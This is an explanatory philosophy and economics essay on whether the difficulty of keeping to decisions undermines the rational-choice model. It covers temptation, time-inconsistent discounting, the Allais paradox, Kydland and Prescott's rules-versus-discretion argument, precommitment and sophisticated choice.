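# Does the difficulty of sticking to a decision undermine the rational-choice model of action?

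## The rational-choice model and the objection to it

The rational-choice model describes a person who can do several things, has beliefs about where each would lead, and prefers some of the results to others. According to the model, she acts rationally when she prefers no available act to the one she performs. The model rests on the idea that rationality is instrumental, a matter of finding effective means to whatever the agent wants. According to Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, this instrumental conception of practical rationality is the dominant one in the social sciences, especially economics, and in philosophy.

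Textbook examples usually concern one choice at one moment, such as whether to take the bus or a taxi. Writing a book or saving for retirement requires the agent to settle on a course and stay on it through many later moments, at each of which she could do something else. Critics object that the model does not properly account for this persistence. An agent who is free at every moment to do what she then most prefers will often abandon courses that she had good reason to complete.

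Worries about backsliding are much older than the rational-choice model. Socrates attributed weak-willed behaviour to a miscalculation of pleasures and pains, while Plato thought the irrational parts of the soul had taken control. But both of them, along with Aristotle, considered it a paradigm of practical irrationality, as Bermúdez recounts in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*. The modern objection adds that backsliding seems rational by the model's own rule of choice.

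### Preferences, utility and the rule of choice

A preference is a comparison. To prefer one option to another is to take it to be the more desirable or choice-worthy of the two. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), begin with two conditions on rational preferences. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, ranking one above the other or the two level. Transitivity means that if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then she ranks C at least as high as A. An agent who meets both conditions can put any finite set of options in order, from least to most preferred, and attach a number to each. These numbers are utilities. The function *u* that assigns them has to satisfy a single requirement:

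*u*(A) ≤ *u*(B) if and only if the agent ranks B at least as high as A.

Utility in this sense records how an agent ranks the options, not how much pleasure they bring. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking of three options as well as 1, 2 and 500 do. To "maximise utility" is to choose the option one ranks highest. Choices under risk need a scale on which the relative sizes of the gaps also matter, which theorists construct from the agent's preferences among lotteries. The rule is then to maximise expected utility, the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Most of the argument about sticking to decisions does not need this scale, since it arises even when the agent knows what each act will bring.

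The objection requires a preference to be a judgement that explains choice and is distinct from it. Some economists instead identify preference with choice, so that whatever a person picks is by definition what she preferred. On that reading nobody can act against her preferences, and the objection cannot arise. Most philosophers and decision theorists, Steele and Stefánsson report, think of preference as the kind of judgement the objection requires. Chrisoula Andreou works with a similar notion in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, and points out that behaviour can have sources other than preference, such as habit and unthinking follow-through on an earlier plan. A defender of the model who accepts this notion of preference can no longer reply, whenever someone resists a temptation, that the person must have preferred to resist because she did.

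### The coffee break

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices that an agent will face, in order. Each choice point has a branch for each option, and each branch leads to another choice point or a final outcome. A plan specifies one branch for each choice point that the agent might reach. Johanna Thoma (2017) gives a simple example in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*. Someone likes to stream a TV show during her afternoon coffee break. At the start of the break, *t1*, she can watch an episode or leave the show alone. If she watches one, she then chooses at *t2* whether to stop or watch another.

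```
t1 --- watch nothing ------------------------------ O0
   \-- watch one episode --- t2 --- stop ---------- O1
                                \-- watch another - O2
```

With O0 she finishes her work, but her break is boring. With O1 she has an interesting break and still finishes her work. With O2 she sees two episodes and does not finish her work. Her rankings are as follows.

| Time | Most preferred | Second | Least preferred |
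|---|---|---|---|
| *t1*, start of the break | O1 | O0 | O2 |
| *t2*, after the first episode | O2 | O1 | O0 |
| *t3*, after the second episode | O1 | O0 | O2 |

At *t1* the best plan is plainly to watch one episode and stop. At *t2* she would rather go on. If she follows that preference she arrives at *t3* wishing that she had not, with the outcome that she ranked last when the break began. Decision theorists call this a temptation problem: the agent's preferences shift for a while towards an option that she ranks lower both before and after. (One common explanation is that rewards close at hand loom large.)

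Each row of the table is a complete and transitive ranking, so at each moment the viewer's preferences meet both conditions on rational preference. Her trouble arises because the ranking changes from one row to the next. But O1 ranks above O0 in all three rows, so she always prefers watching one episode and stopping to watching nothing.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Thoma describes the puzzle as a conflict within instrumental rationality. The viewer seems to do better by her own standards if she resists the second episode without paying for a device to hold her back, so giving in looks irrational. But resisting means acting against her preference at the time, which also looks irrational. Andreou raises the same problem for commitment in general, which can seem "either redundant or irrational". If the agent prefers the option she has committed to, the commitment adds nothing,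 and if she prefers something else, keeping the commitment means choosing an option she ranks lower.

(Amartya Sen's well-known critique of rational choice theory uses "commitment" differently, for action that is unconnected with the agent's own welfare, as Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, and in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) Sen extends it to following rules that go beyond the pursuit of one's own goals. A person who sticks to her plan for the coffee break is pursuing a goal of her own, so the difficulty here would remain even if nobody ever acted from commitment in Sen's sense.)

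The objection comes down to three claims:

1. An act is rational only if the agent prefers no other available act at the time.
2. Keeping to a well-chosen course sometimes means doing what one does not then prefer.
3. Keeping to the course in such a case, unaided, can be rational.

"Unaided" means without any arrangement that removes or penalises the alternative, such as a friend who takes away the remote control. Suppose the viewer stops after one episode although she would rather go on, as in the cases the second claim describes. Her act is irrational under the first claim but may be rational under the third. Any two of the claims are consistent, but all three together are not.

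The first claim applies the model's rule moment by moment. Verbeek writes that it is "almost axiomatic" in rational choice theory that a rational agent considers only the options ahead of her. A past decision therefore seems to give her no reason to do anything, unless it has changed her remaining options or how she ranks them. This view has some appeal, since people often change their minds for good reason and the later view can be the better one. Thoma takes an example from Andreou in which a woman resolves, on good information, to give birth without an epidural, but asks for one during labour. Few people would tell her that rationality requires her to keep her resolution.

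An example from Bermúdez supports the second claim. Someone who has agreed to be the designated driver turns down a drink. If he wants to be the driver more than he wants the drink, he is doing what he most wants, and it is hard to see how he is exercising self-control. Self-control in the full sense seems to require acting against one's current preference.

Both common sense and an argument support the third claim. A viewer who does not trust herself at *t2* can protect her afternoon by never turning the show on. She then misses an episode she would have enjoyed, and Thoma observes that she could have protected her afternoon without missing it if she had been able to stop. It would be odd for rationality to require her to give up the episode.

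Verbeek shows that the problem extends beyond temptation. A buyer without cash promises to pay $100 tomorrow for a painting he wants to take home today. The seller is leaving for a remote place, and the two will probably never meet again. On the standard picture, the buyer will have no reason to pay once he has the painting. A seller who foresees this will not hand it over, so a sale that both of them wanted falls through. This happens without any moment of weakness, since the buyer wants the painting and would rather keep his money both today and tomorrow.

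Verbeek also distinguishes external from internal critics. External critics reject instrumental rationality altogether and hold that reason helps determine which ends to pursue. Internal critics accept that rationality is about serving one's own ends but deny that the orthodox theory expresses this correctly. The three claims belong to an internal criticism, so a defender cannot dismiss them by saying that the critic has assumed some higher standard of prudence, because the only measure of success in the coffee-break example is the viewer's own ranking of three outcomes.

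### Which claim to give up

Defenders of the orthodox theory keep the first two claims and drop the third. Steele and Stefánsson, who take this side, write that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil an earlier plan would "seem to defy the very notion of preference". On this view, a rational viewer who foresees what will happen at *t2* must either find a way to bind herself or not start watching the show.

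They also mention that one could reject the second claim. An agent may care about honouring her earlier decisions. If she does, the description of the outcomes should include that concern, since "two episodes and a broken resolution" is a different outcome from "two episodes". Once she ranks the fully described outcomes, she may most prefer to stop, and she then needs no special power to act against her preferences. Thoma's own suggestion is that the ranking at *t2* may misrepresent what the viewer wants all along. Thoma thereby rejects the first claim if "prefer" refers to the ranking the viewer has at that moment, or the second if it refers to the ranking that the viewer's underlying desires support.

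Others reject the first claim outright. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that an act is rational if it results from the best way of deliberating, even when another act would better serve the agent's preferences at the time (summarised by Andreou in *Dynamic Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). Michael Bratman argues that people rely on plans because they have limited time and powers of thought. Sergio Tenenbaum describes the view Bratman set out to correct as one on which an agent is rational if she chooses, on each occasion, the action that best satisfies her desires. Bratman objected that such a theory is incomplete without principles for intentions about the future. He later moved away from the idea that a rational planner acts against her current preferences, and suggested that she may instead be under rational pressure to change them, an objection that bears more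 on the second claim than the first. Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reject the first claim on different grounds. They argue that a person engaged in a long project is permitted, at many points, to do something other than what would be best at that moment, and that what matters is that she does so often enough to complete the project.

A more radical criticism is that the whole debate leaves out the will. The debate treats persistence as a question of which act ranks highest at each moment, as if an agent had only to rank the options and decide. *Resolution and Resolve*, a paper on what it is to keep a resolution, makes a similar complaint that philosophers who pose the problem moment by moment have adopted unexamined assumptions from economics. The literature on resolute choice lends the suspicion some support. According to Bermúdez, theorists there have argued at length about whether it is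 rational to stick to a plan against one's present preferences, but have hardly discussed how anyone manages it.

### A standard and a description

Theorists use the model both as a standard for how people ought to choose, given their preferences and beliefs, and as a hypothesis about how they do choose. Failures to stick to a decision can refute the hypothesis, but they don't refute the standard, just as a mistake in addition doesn't refute arithmetic. According to Peter and Schmid, Sen's critique concerns both uses, since it bears on rational choice theory's power to explain behaviour and, separately, on the nature of rationality.

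Of three imagined viewers at *t2*, the first prefers a second episode and watches it. She behaves as the description predicts and also meets the standard. This is the case that critics of the standard complain about, because she has wrecked her plan for the afternoon and the model gives no grounds for faulting her choice.

The second viewer also prefers to go on, but she stops. If the rational-choice model describes how people act, she is a counterexample. According to *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, the framework of decision theory suggests that people always give in to temptation, so self-control is what needs explaining. If the model is instead a standard for rational action, the critic must also show that she was rational to stop.

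The third viewer still thinks at *t2* that stopping would be better, but watches the second episode anyway. This is weakness of will in the traditional sense. It poses no difficulty for the model as a standard of rationality, which counts her as irrational, but the model fails as a description of her behaviour unless the theorist infers from that behaviour that her preference must have changed. That inference again defines preference as whatever a person chooses, so the theory would fit any behaviour.

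Evidence about how often people abandon their plans therefore bears mainly on the descriptive claim. People often break their diets, but this does not show that the first claim is false as a standard. Cases where people keep their diets would count against it only if there were also reason to think that they had acted rationally against what they preferred at the time.

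## How the best plan stops being the best

After one episode, the viewer no longer thought her plan to stop was best, although nothing had happened during the coffee break that she could not have foreseen. Decision theorists call a choice dynamically inconsistent when it departs from the plan that was best earlier, although nothing unforeseen has happened. Someone who calls off a picnic after an unexpected storm warning is not dynamically inconsistent, because she is responding to news.

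Without any news or error, a plan can lose its place at the top because of how the agent discounts the future, because of her attitude to risk, or because the plan was useful only while other people expected her to carry it out. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other routes too, such as the circular preferences of Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who accepts more and more pain for money in imperceptible steps, and Abraham's choice between obeying God and sparing his son, two options that he cannot rank.)

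### Discounting and the distance from now

People usually give a benefit less weight the further off it is. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether someone who discounts this way will keep to his own plans. He imagined a man with a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period. The man faces no risk, and his later desires and means turn out exactly as he expected. He picks the plan with the greatest total utility, with the utility at each date weighted by how far off it is.

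That weight can depend on the calendar date or on the date's distance from the present. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September. If the day matters to him because it is his birthday, the weight he gives it stays the same as it approaches. If he gives it little weight because it is months away, the weight will probably rise as the day gets closer. Strotz thought economists had overlooked the distinction because it makes no difference in a theory that treats the present date as fixed.

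Let λ(*d*) be the weight on utility that is *d* days away, with λ(0) = 1. Seen from day τ, the value of a plan that provides consumption *C*ₜ on each day *t* is the sum, over all days, of

λ(*t* − τ) · *u*(*C*ₜ).

Strotz worked in continuous time, but using days makes the steps easier to follow. A birthday would enter through *u*, which can vary by date. We write *u*′ for the gain in utility from a little extra consumption on a given day. Strotz's result follows in five steps if this gain shrinks as consumption rises and the man consumes something every day.

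1. On day 0, the best plan makes the weighted gain from a little extra consumption equal on all days. If it were larger on one day than on another, he could do better by moving some consumption to that day. So for any two days *s* and *t*, λ(*s*) · *u*′(*C*ₛ) = λ(*t*) · *u*′(*C*ₜ).
2. When day τ arrives, both days are τ days nearer. The best plan for the remaining stock now satisfies λ(*s* − τ) · *u*′(*C*ₛ) = λ(*t* − τ) · *u*′(*C*ₜ).
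3. The original plan can satisfy both conditions only if the two days keep the same relative weight, so that λ(*t*)/λ(*s*) = λ(*t* − τ)/λ(*s* − τ).
4. Let *s* be day τ itself and *t* the day after. The right-hand side becomes λ(1)/λ(0), which is just λ(1). Call this number *k*. Then λ(τ + 1) = *k* · λ(τ), whatever τ is.
5. Since λ(0) = 1, it follows that λ(1) = *k*, λ(2) = *k*², and in general λ(*t*) = *k*ᵗ.

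Conversely, if λ(*t*) = *k*ᵗ, both sides of the equation in step 3 equal *k* to the power *t* − *s*, however much time has passed, so re-planning always confirms the original plan. This is exponential discounting, which Strotz called the "harmony case". Each further day of delay shrinks a benefit's weight by the same proportion. An exponential discounter who decides in 1956 how to divide his consumption between 1957 and 1958 will make the same division in 1957, because the relative importance of the two years has not changed. Someone who discounts by any other function of distance will, in some choices, revise a plan that was best when he made it.

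The theorem covers only weights that depend on distance from now. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a more general result for agents whose weights may change with age in any way. Such an agent never revises its plans, in any environment, exactly when its weights at each later time are its original weights multiplied by some common factor. Someone who cares equally about every day up to a fixed date, and not at all about later days, meets this condition without discounting exponentially. An agent that always cares about only the current step and the next one does not meet it. In the paper's example, such an agent can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows with waiting. At every step it prefers to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything.

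### A hundred now or a hundred and ten tomorrow

Lattimore and Hutter report that many people say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. If the value of money on the day it arrives is the number of dollars, three ways of discounting give the following values.

| How the agent discounts | Day 0: $100 on day 30 | Day 0: $110 on day 31 | Day 30: $100 now | Day 30: $110 tomorrow |
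|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything later counts for 0.8 | 80 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| Each day of delay multiplies by 0.95 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 100 | 104.5 |
| A delay of *d* days divides by 1 + *d* | 3.2 | 3.4 | 100 | 55 |

In the top row, both sums are in the future on day 0 and are weighted by 0.8, so the agent prefers the larger one. On day 30, the $100 is available immediately and counts in full, while the $110 is still weighted by 0.8. The agent who planned to wait now takes the smaller sum.

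This row is a simple case of present-biased discounting, which gives extra weight to what happens now. In the usual version, the weights on today, tomorrow and the day after are 1, βδ and βδ², where δ is a constant daily discount factor and β, a number below 1, further reduces the weight on every day after today. According to Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this form in 1968 and David Laibson later developed it. Here β is 0.8 and δ is 1.

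The agent in the middle row discounts exponentially and never reverses his preference. Each additional day of waiting reduces a reward's value by 5 per cent, and the extra $10 always more than makes up for that. Greater impatience would not produce a reversal either. An agent who multiplies by 0.9 for each day of delay values $110 tomorrow at $99 today, so on day 30 he prefers the $100, as he already did on day 0.

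The bottom row shows hyperbolic discounting, in which an extra day of delay matters a great deal when the reward is close and hardly at all when it is distant. The formula is 1/(1 + κ*d*), where κ sets how steeply the agent discounts and is 1 in the table. The larger sum is worth more to the agent until nine days before the $100 is due, when both are worth 10. After that, the smaller sum is worth more. So this agent changes his mind more than a week before he can act on it, whereas the present-biased agent in the top row changes his mind only on the day itself. This difference matters to anyone who wants to arrange safeguards in time.

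Strotz supposed that most people are "born" with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that upbringing teaches them to plan more consistently. His evidence was informal, and included resolutions that begin "I resolve, starting next ..." and the US Army's practice of offering volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted. (Psychologists have since observed preference reversals in experiments with humans and other animals.)

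Strotz thought it was not rational to keep following a plan merely because it was once optimal, so he did not regard the change of plan itself as a lapse of reason. But he thought a rational person would anticipate the conflict and either bind himself in advance or choose a plan that he would actually follow. Strotz thus accepted the first of the three claims behind the objection, that a rational agent never does what she disprefers at the time, and he held that anything reason can do about temptation must be done before it arrives.

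### Attitudes to risk

A person who discounts exponentially, or not at all, can still overturn her own plans if she treats risk in a certain way. The rule of maximising expected utility depends on the independence axiom. Suppose that a person prefers X to Y. Under the axiom, as Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, states it, she must also prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z, given the same probability of Z. In symbols, for any probability *p* above 0 and below 1:

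if X ≻ Y, then [X with probability *p*, otherwise Z] ≻ [Y with probability *p*, otherwise Z].

The idea is plausible. If Z comes up, it makes no difference which lottery she chose. Otherwise, her choice determines whether she gets X or Y, and she prefers X.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a counterexample in 1952. He stated the sums in millions of francs, but later writers usually use dollars. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, present it as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, roughly as follows.

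| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Option A pays $1 million for certain. Option B offers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Option C offers an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and option D offers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people prefer A to B but D to C.

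No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. With sums in millions, preferring A to B means that

*u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.01 *u*(0), and so 0.11 *u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10 *u*(5) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1) + 0.89 *u*(0), and so 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other, and the table shows how the independence axiom leads to the contradiction. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 bring the same prize whichever option the person takes, so under the axiom only the first eleven tickets should count. On those tickets A is the same as C, and B is the same as D.

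It is unclear how common the pattern is. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments and judged it fragile, according to Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022). It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, for example, and can reverse under other conditions. That matters for the model as a description of behaviour, but Allais meant his example as an argument about "the rational man", not "the real man", as Mongin (2018) shows from the debates of the time in *The Allais Paradox*. For that argument, it is enough that a careful person could have these preferences. Bradley and Stefánsson mention two reasons she might give. She may want to avoid the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million, or she may care more about eliminating a risk than about reducing it by one percentage point.

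So far this is a pair of single choices, with no plan to abandon. In 1968, Howard Raiffa turned it into a problem about plans, using an example that Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A woman will draw one ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, she wins a prize, Q. If it is white, she chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

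```
draw --- orange (89 in 100) --- prize Q
     \-- white (11 in 100) ---- choose --- $1 million for certain

\-- gamble: $5 million (10/11)

or nothing (1/11)
```

At 8.55 she has to say what she will choose if the ball is white. She draws at 9.00 and makes the actual choice at 9.05.

Suppose first that Q is nothing. If she plans to gamble, her overall chance of winning $5 million is 11/100 × 10/11, or 10 per cent, which is option D. If she plans to take the million, she has option C. She prefers D to C, so at 8.55 she plans to gamble. She then draws a white ball and must choose between a certain million and a gamble with a 1/11 risk of winning nothing. Given her dislike of risk, she may well prefer the certain million, and if she does, she drops her plan halfway through.

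Preferring the gamble after a white ball would not solve her problem. If Q is $1 million, the two plans amount to A and B, so at 8.55 she plans to take the certain million. At 9.05 she would then drop that plan and gamble. She faces the same choice after a white ball whatever Q was, but her plan for it depends on Q, so she would abandon her plan for one of the two values of Q. She does learn at 9.00 that the ball is white, but she had made her plan for exactly that event.

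Bradley and Stefánsson set out the two assumptions the argument needs. The first is separability (they call it "Consequentialism"), which says that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on earlier plans or on outcomes that are no longer possible. The second, which they call "Reduction", is that she values a plan exactly as she would value a single lottery with the same overall chances. The economist Mark Machina rejects separability and holds that a risk she has already run can still properly affect her choice. Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that this fits her motives, since at 9.05 she can remove all risk and all prospect of regret by taking the million, whatever the orange balls would have brought.

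They reject the other assumption instead. If she knows that she will choose after the draw, she should plan from the start to take the million, even though she would pick D over C if she had to choose before it. She then keeps to her plan. Their reply works for someone who cares about regret or certainty, but it makes her ranking of two plans depend on when she will learn the result of the draw, not only on the chances of each prize. Someone who judges plans by their overall chances still faces the inconsistency.

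### Plans that work by being expected

The planner in Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) is a government. It knows the size and timing of its policies' effects, and everyone agrees on what it should aim for. The paper shows that the government will still generally fail to achieve the best result if at each moment it does what is best from then on.

One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. The government would most like nobody to build there, which is also the best outcome for society. If people do build, the government will do better to pay for dams and levees than to let the houses flood. The best plan at the outset is never to build levees, even if houses appear, because households who believed the government would stick to this plan would stay away. But households can predict that the government will want to protect the houses once they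 are standing, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees.

A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's two-period proof shows where the plan comes apart. Let π be the amount of flood protection, *x* the number of houses, and *S*(*x*, π) the value of the result for society. Households decide how much to build by looking at the protection they expect, so *x* = *X*(π). A government that decides after the houses have gone up has to take *x* as given, and it adds protection until a little more would bring no further gain:

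∂*S*/∂π = 0.

A government choosing a plan that households will believe has to count a further effect, since the plan also influences how many of them build:

∂*S*/∂π + (∂*S*/∂*x*) · (d*X*/dπ) = 0.

More protection attracts more houses, and more houses on the flood plain make society worse off, so the extra term is negative. Society would therefore gain if the government committed in advance to less protection than it would otherwise choose later. But by the time the government acts, the households have already built, so the extra term no longer enters its calculation.

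Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, because the government considers the whole future at every stage. A conflict of interests is not the cause either. Stokey (2003) remarks in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it is easy to see why citizens complain about a greedy despot or quarrel when their goals differ, but that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

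Patent law has the same structure. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected this would have had less reason to invent. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) also mentions tax rates and monetary policy. The problem can arise between just two people as well. Verbeek's buyer needs the seller to expect payment, but only until the painting is his.

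### Whether the agent's preferences have changed

Under non-exponential discounting, the agent's preferences do change. He ranks $110 above $100 on day 0 and below it on day 30. Strotz held that the man is "a different person with a new discount function", the old one moved forward in time, even though he has applied the same formula throughout. Shefrin adds that an exponential discounter's utility function also changes as the present moves, but his ranking of the remaining plans does not. The change in ranking causes the problem, and it also occurs in the coffee break example, where the viewer's ranking changes at *t2*.

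Raiffa's urn is harder to classify. The woman ranks lotteries the same way at 9.05 as at 8.55, but by 9.05 each act amounts to a different lottery. Before the draw, "gamble" meant a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and after the draw it means a 10/11 chance. Lotito therefore separates such cases from changing tastes, while Shefrin counts them as one way that utility functions change. Both descriptions are defensible, because her ranking of the two acts reverses although her ranking of lotteries stays the same.

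On the flood plain, the government ranks the three outcomes in the same order from beginning to end. This limits some defences of sticking to a plan. If a preference has shifted, a defender can argue that the later ranking misrepresents what the agent wants all along. That argument doesn't apply here, because the same ranking that favoured a plan never to build levees favours building them once the houses are up. The buyer with the painting on his wall hasn't changed his preferences either, so anyone who thinks it rational for him to pay needs a reason that doesn't depend on correcting them.

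## Predicting and binding one's later self

A defender who keeps the rational-choice model unchanged will say that the buyer has no reason to pay for the painting and the viewer has no reason to stop after one episode. On this view, an agent's earlier plan gives her no reason to follow it, and she should predict her later choices and plan around them, much as she does with tomorrow's weather. The defender must then explain how a rational agent finishes anything.

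### Strotz's two remedies

Strotz, who proved that only exponential discounters go on confirming their plans, described two things that other people can do once they notice the problem. One is precommitment, removing some of one's later options or attaching a penalty to them. The epigraph to his paper comes from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz also gave everyday examples. People join Christmas savings clubs that pay poor returns, and he took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He expected people to regret such arrangements later, since otherwise they would have had no reason to make them.

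The other remedy is consistent planning. The agent discards every plan she will not carry out and picks the best of the rest. Strotz treats her future disobedience as a limit on what she can attain, in addition to her budget. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou 2021) describes the modern version, in which a person's selves at different times are the players in a game. A strategy is an equilibrium if, at every date, the act it prescribes is best by that date's standard, given that all later selves will follow the same strategy.

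Strotz thought people would always prefer to bind themselves if they could be certain about the future. But tastes and opportunities change unexpectedly, so people also pay to keep their options open. He was also uneasy about letting one self rule the others, since a man might sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure. He had more confidence in commitments that begin only after a couple of years, because someone who divides resources between two distant dates has no immediate pleasure at stake.

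### The coffee break solved backwards

The usual way to find a consistent plan is backward induction. The agent starts with the last choice in the decision tree, works out what she will do there, and treats that as settled when she considers the choice before it. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* applies this method to the coffee break.

1. At *t2* the viewer will choose between stopping (O1) and watching a second episode (O2). She will then prefer O2, so she will go on watching.
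2. At *t1*, starting the show therefore leads to O2. O1 is still on the diagram, but no choice she makes at *t1* will bring it about.
3. She is left with a choice between watching nothing (O0) and O2. At *t1* she prefers O0, so she watches nothing.

Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. A naive chooser follows the plan that now looks best without asking whether she will carry it out. She turns on the show intending to stop, changes her mind at *t2*, and ends up with O2 and her work unfinished. A sophisticated chooser avoids that result but sits through a boring break, even though at every moment she prefers one episode to none.

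Precommitment gives her another branch. Suppose she can set a timer that locks the screen after one episode.

```
t1 --- watch nothing --------------------------- O0
   \-- watch one episode --- t2 --- (goes on) -- O2
   \-- set timer, watch one episode ------------ O1, less the cost of the timer
```

She will set the timer if she still prefers watching one episode, even with the nuisance of the timer, to a boring break. Ulysses had similar options. He could have avoided the Sirens and never heard their song, or sailed past them unbound and died. He had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the song and survive.

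Precommitment also helps where nobody's preferences change. If the buyer of the painting can sign a contract that a court will enforce, the sale goes ahead, and he and the seller both gain. On the flood plain, a ban on levees would also work as a precommitment, provided later governments could not repeal it.

### When foresight makes things worse

Foresight can do harm as well as good. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin study a person who must do something exactly once within a fixed number of periods. In each period she can do it or wait, but she cannot commit herself to a later date. She has a present bias, so she gives everything after the current period half weight, but she does not otherwise discount the future.

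In their main example, a cinema shows a different film on each of four Saturdays. The first is mediocre, the second good, the third great, and the last, which stars Johnny Depp, is the best. They are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. She must give up one Saturday to write a report for work. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so only the value of the missed film matters.

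If she is naive, she puts the report off on the first Saturday because missing a film worth 3 today seems worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which now counts as 2.5. She puts it off again on the second Saturday, when she compares 5 with 4, and on the third, when she compares 8 with 6.5. She writes the report on the last Saturday and misses the best film.

If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would not write the report on the third Saturday. If she waited on the second Saturday, she would therefore miss the Depp film, a discounted loss of 6.5, so she will write the report that day, at a loss of 5. Since she can rely on this, she sees the mediocre film on the first Saturday.

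Suppose instead that there is no report, and she has a free ticket to just one of the films. Seeing a film brings pleasure at once but means giving up the chance of a better one later. On the third Saturday she would take the great film, because 8 is more than half of 13. Knowing this, she would take the good film on the second Saturday, since it is worth 5 and the great one counts as 4. So she takes the mediocre film on the first Saturday, since it is worth 3 and the good one counts as 2.5. The naive person wrongly believes that she will hold out for the Depp film, so she waits for two Saturdays and then takes the great film on the third.

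| | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film missed to write the report | Mediocre (3) | Depp (13) | Good (5) |
| Film seen with the free ticket | Depp (13) | Great (8) | Mediocre (3) |

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in this model, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. When costs come first, sophistication protects her against procrastination, and she always does at least as well as the naive person in the long run. When rewards come first, it often makes her act too soon. Acting early can still help her if a later period offers a large pleasure followed by an even larger cost, because she may avoid that temptation. Even a slight present bias can do severe damage over many periods, but when costs come first this happens only to naive people, and when rewards come first it happens only to sophisticated people.

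Sophisticated people can also overcorrect. In another example, someone has a weekend to write a paper, which will be better if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday than on Friday night. A person without present bias writes it on Saturday. A sophisticated person writes a worse paper on Friday night because she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday.

The comparisons of long-run welfare are made from the standpoint of an earlier date, when all periods count equally. A defender of the model could object that this standpoint has no special authority, and He and Zhou doubt that there is any uniform criterion for ranking the different types of agent. But the free-ticket example is a problem for the model even without that standpoint. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated person, even with her bias toward the present, values a great film in two weeks at 4 and the mediocre film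 today at 3. She takes the mediocre film, though she would prefer the great one, which a naive person with her tastes would end up seeing. The defender can only answer that she has no way of getting that result, because she would have to believe that she will hold out for the Depp film, and she knows that she won't.

### Why only what lies ahead should count

This forecasting and binding makes sense only if the agent is right to ignore her earlier plans when she chooses. Under the principle of separability, she is. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley applies Adam Elga's argument for this principle to a choice of holidays. Someone cannot rank a scuba holiday against a safari, and adding $50 to either one doesn't make her prefer it. On Monday she puts $50 in the safari box, and on Tuesday she chooses which box to take. If a stranger with the same preferences were offered a safari with $50 or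 a scuba holiday without it, he could take either. Her options and preferences are the same as his and only the history differs, so it would be odd if she had to take the safari. Bradley finds this argument appealing but still thinks it irrational for her to take the scuba holiday, because she could have had it with the $50.

The economist Peter Hammond has a more formal argument, which starts from a condition he calls consequentialism. It requires that the results of an agent's behaviour in a decision tree depend only on which consequences are attainable in that tree, not on how the choices are laid out. He adds separability, which requires her to behave from any later point onwards as she would if the tree began there. Both conditions must hold in all finite decision trees. A recent version, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), covers trees that contain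 both lotteries with known probabilities and uncertain events whose probabilities are not known.

In Raiffa's urn example, separability requires the woman to make the same choice after a white ball whatever the orange balls would have paid, so she must choose either B and D or A and C. Her choices also must not depend on how the decision is laid out, so she must make the same ones when she picks between whole lotteries in advance. She therefore cannot have the preferences Allais described. Hammond derives the independence axiom in this way, and by also assuming continuity he derives the rule of maximising expected utility.

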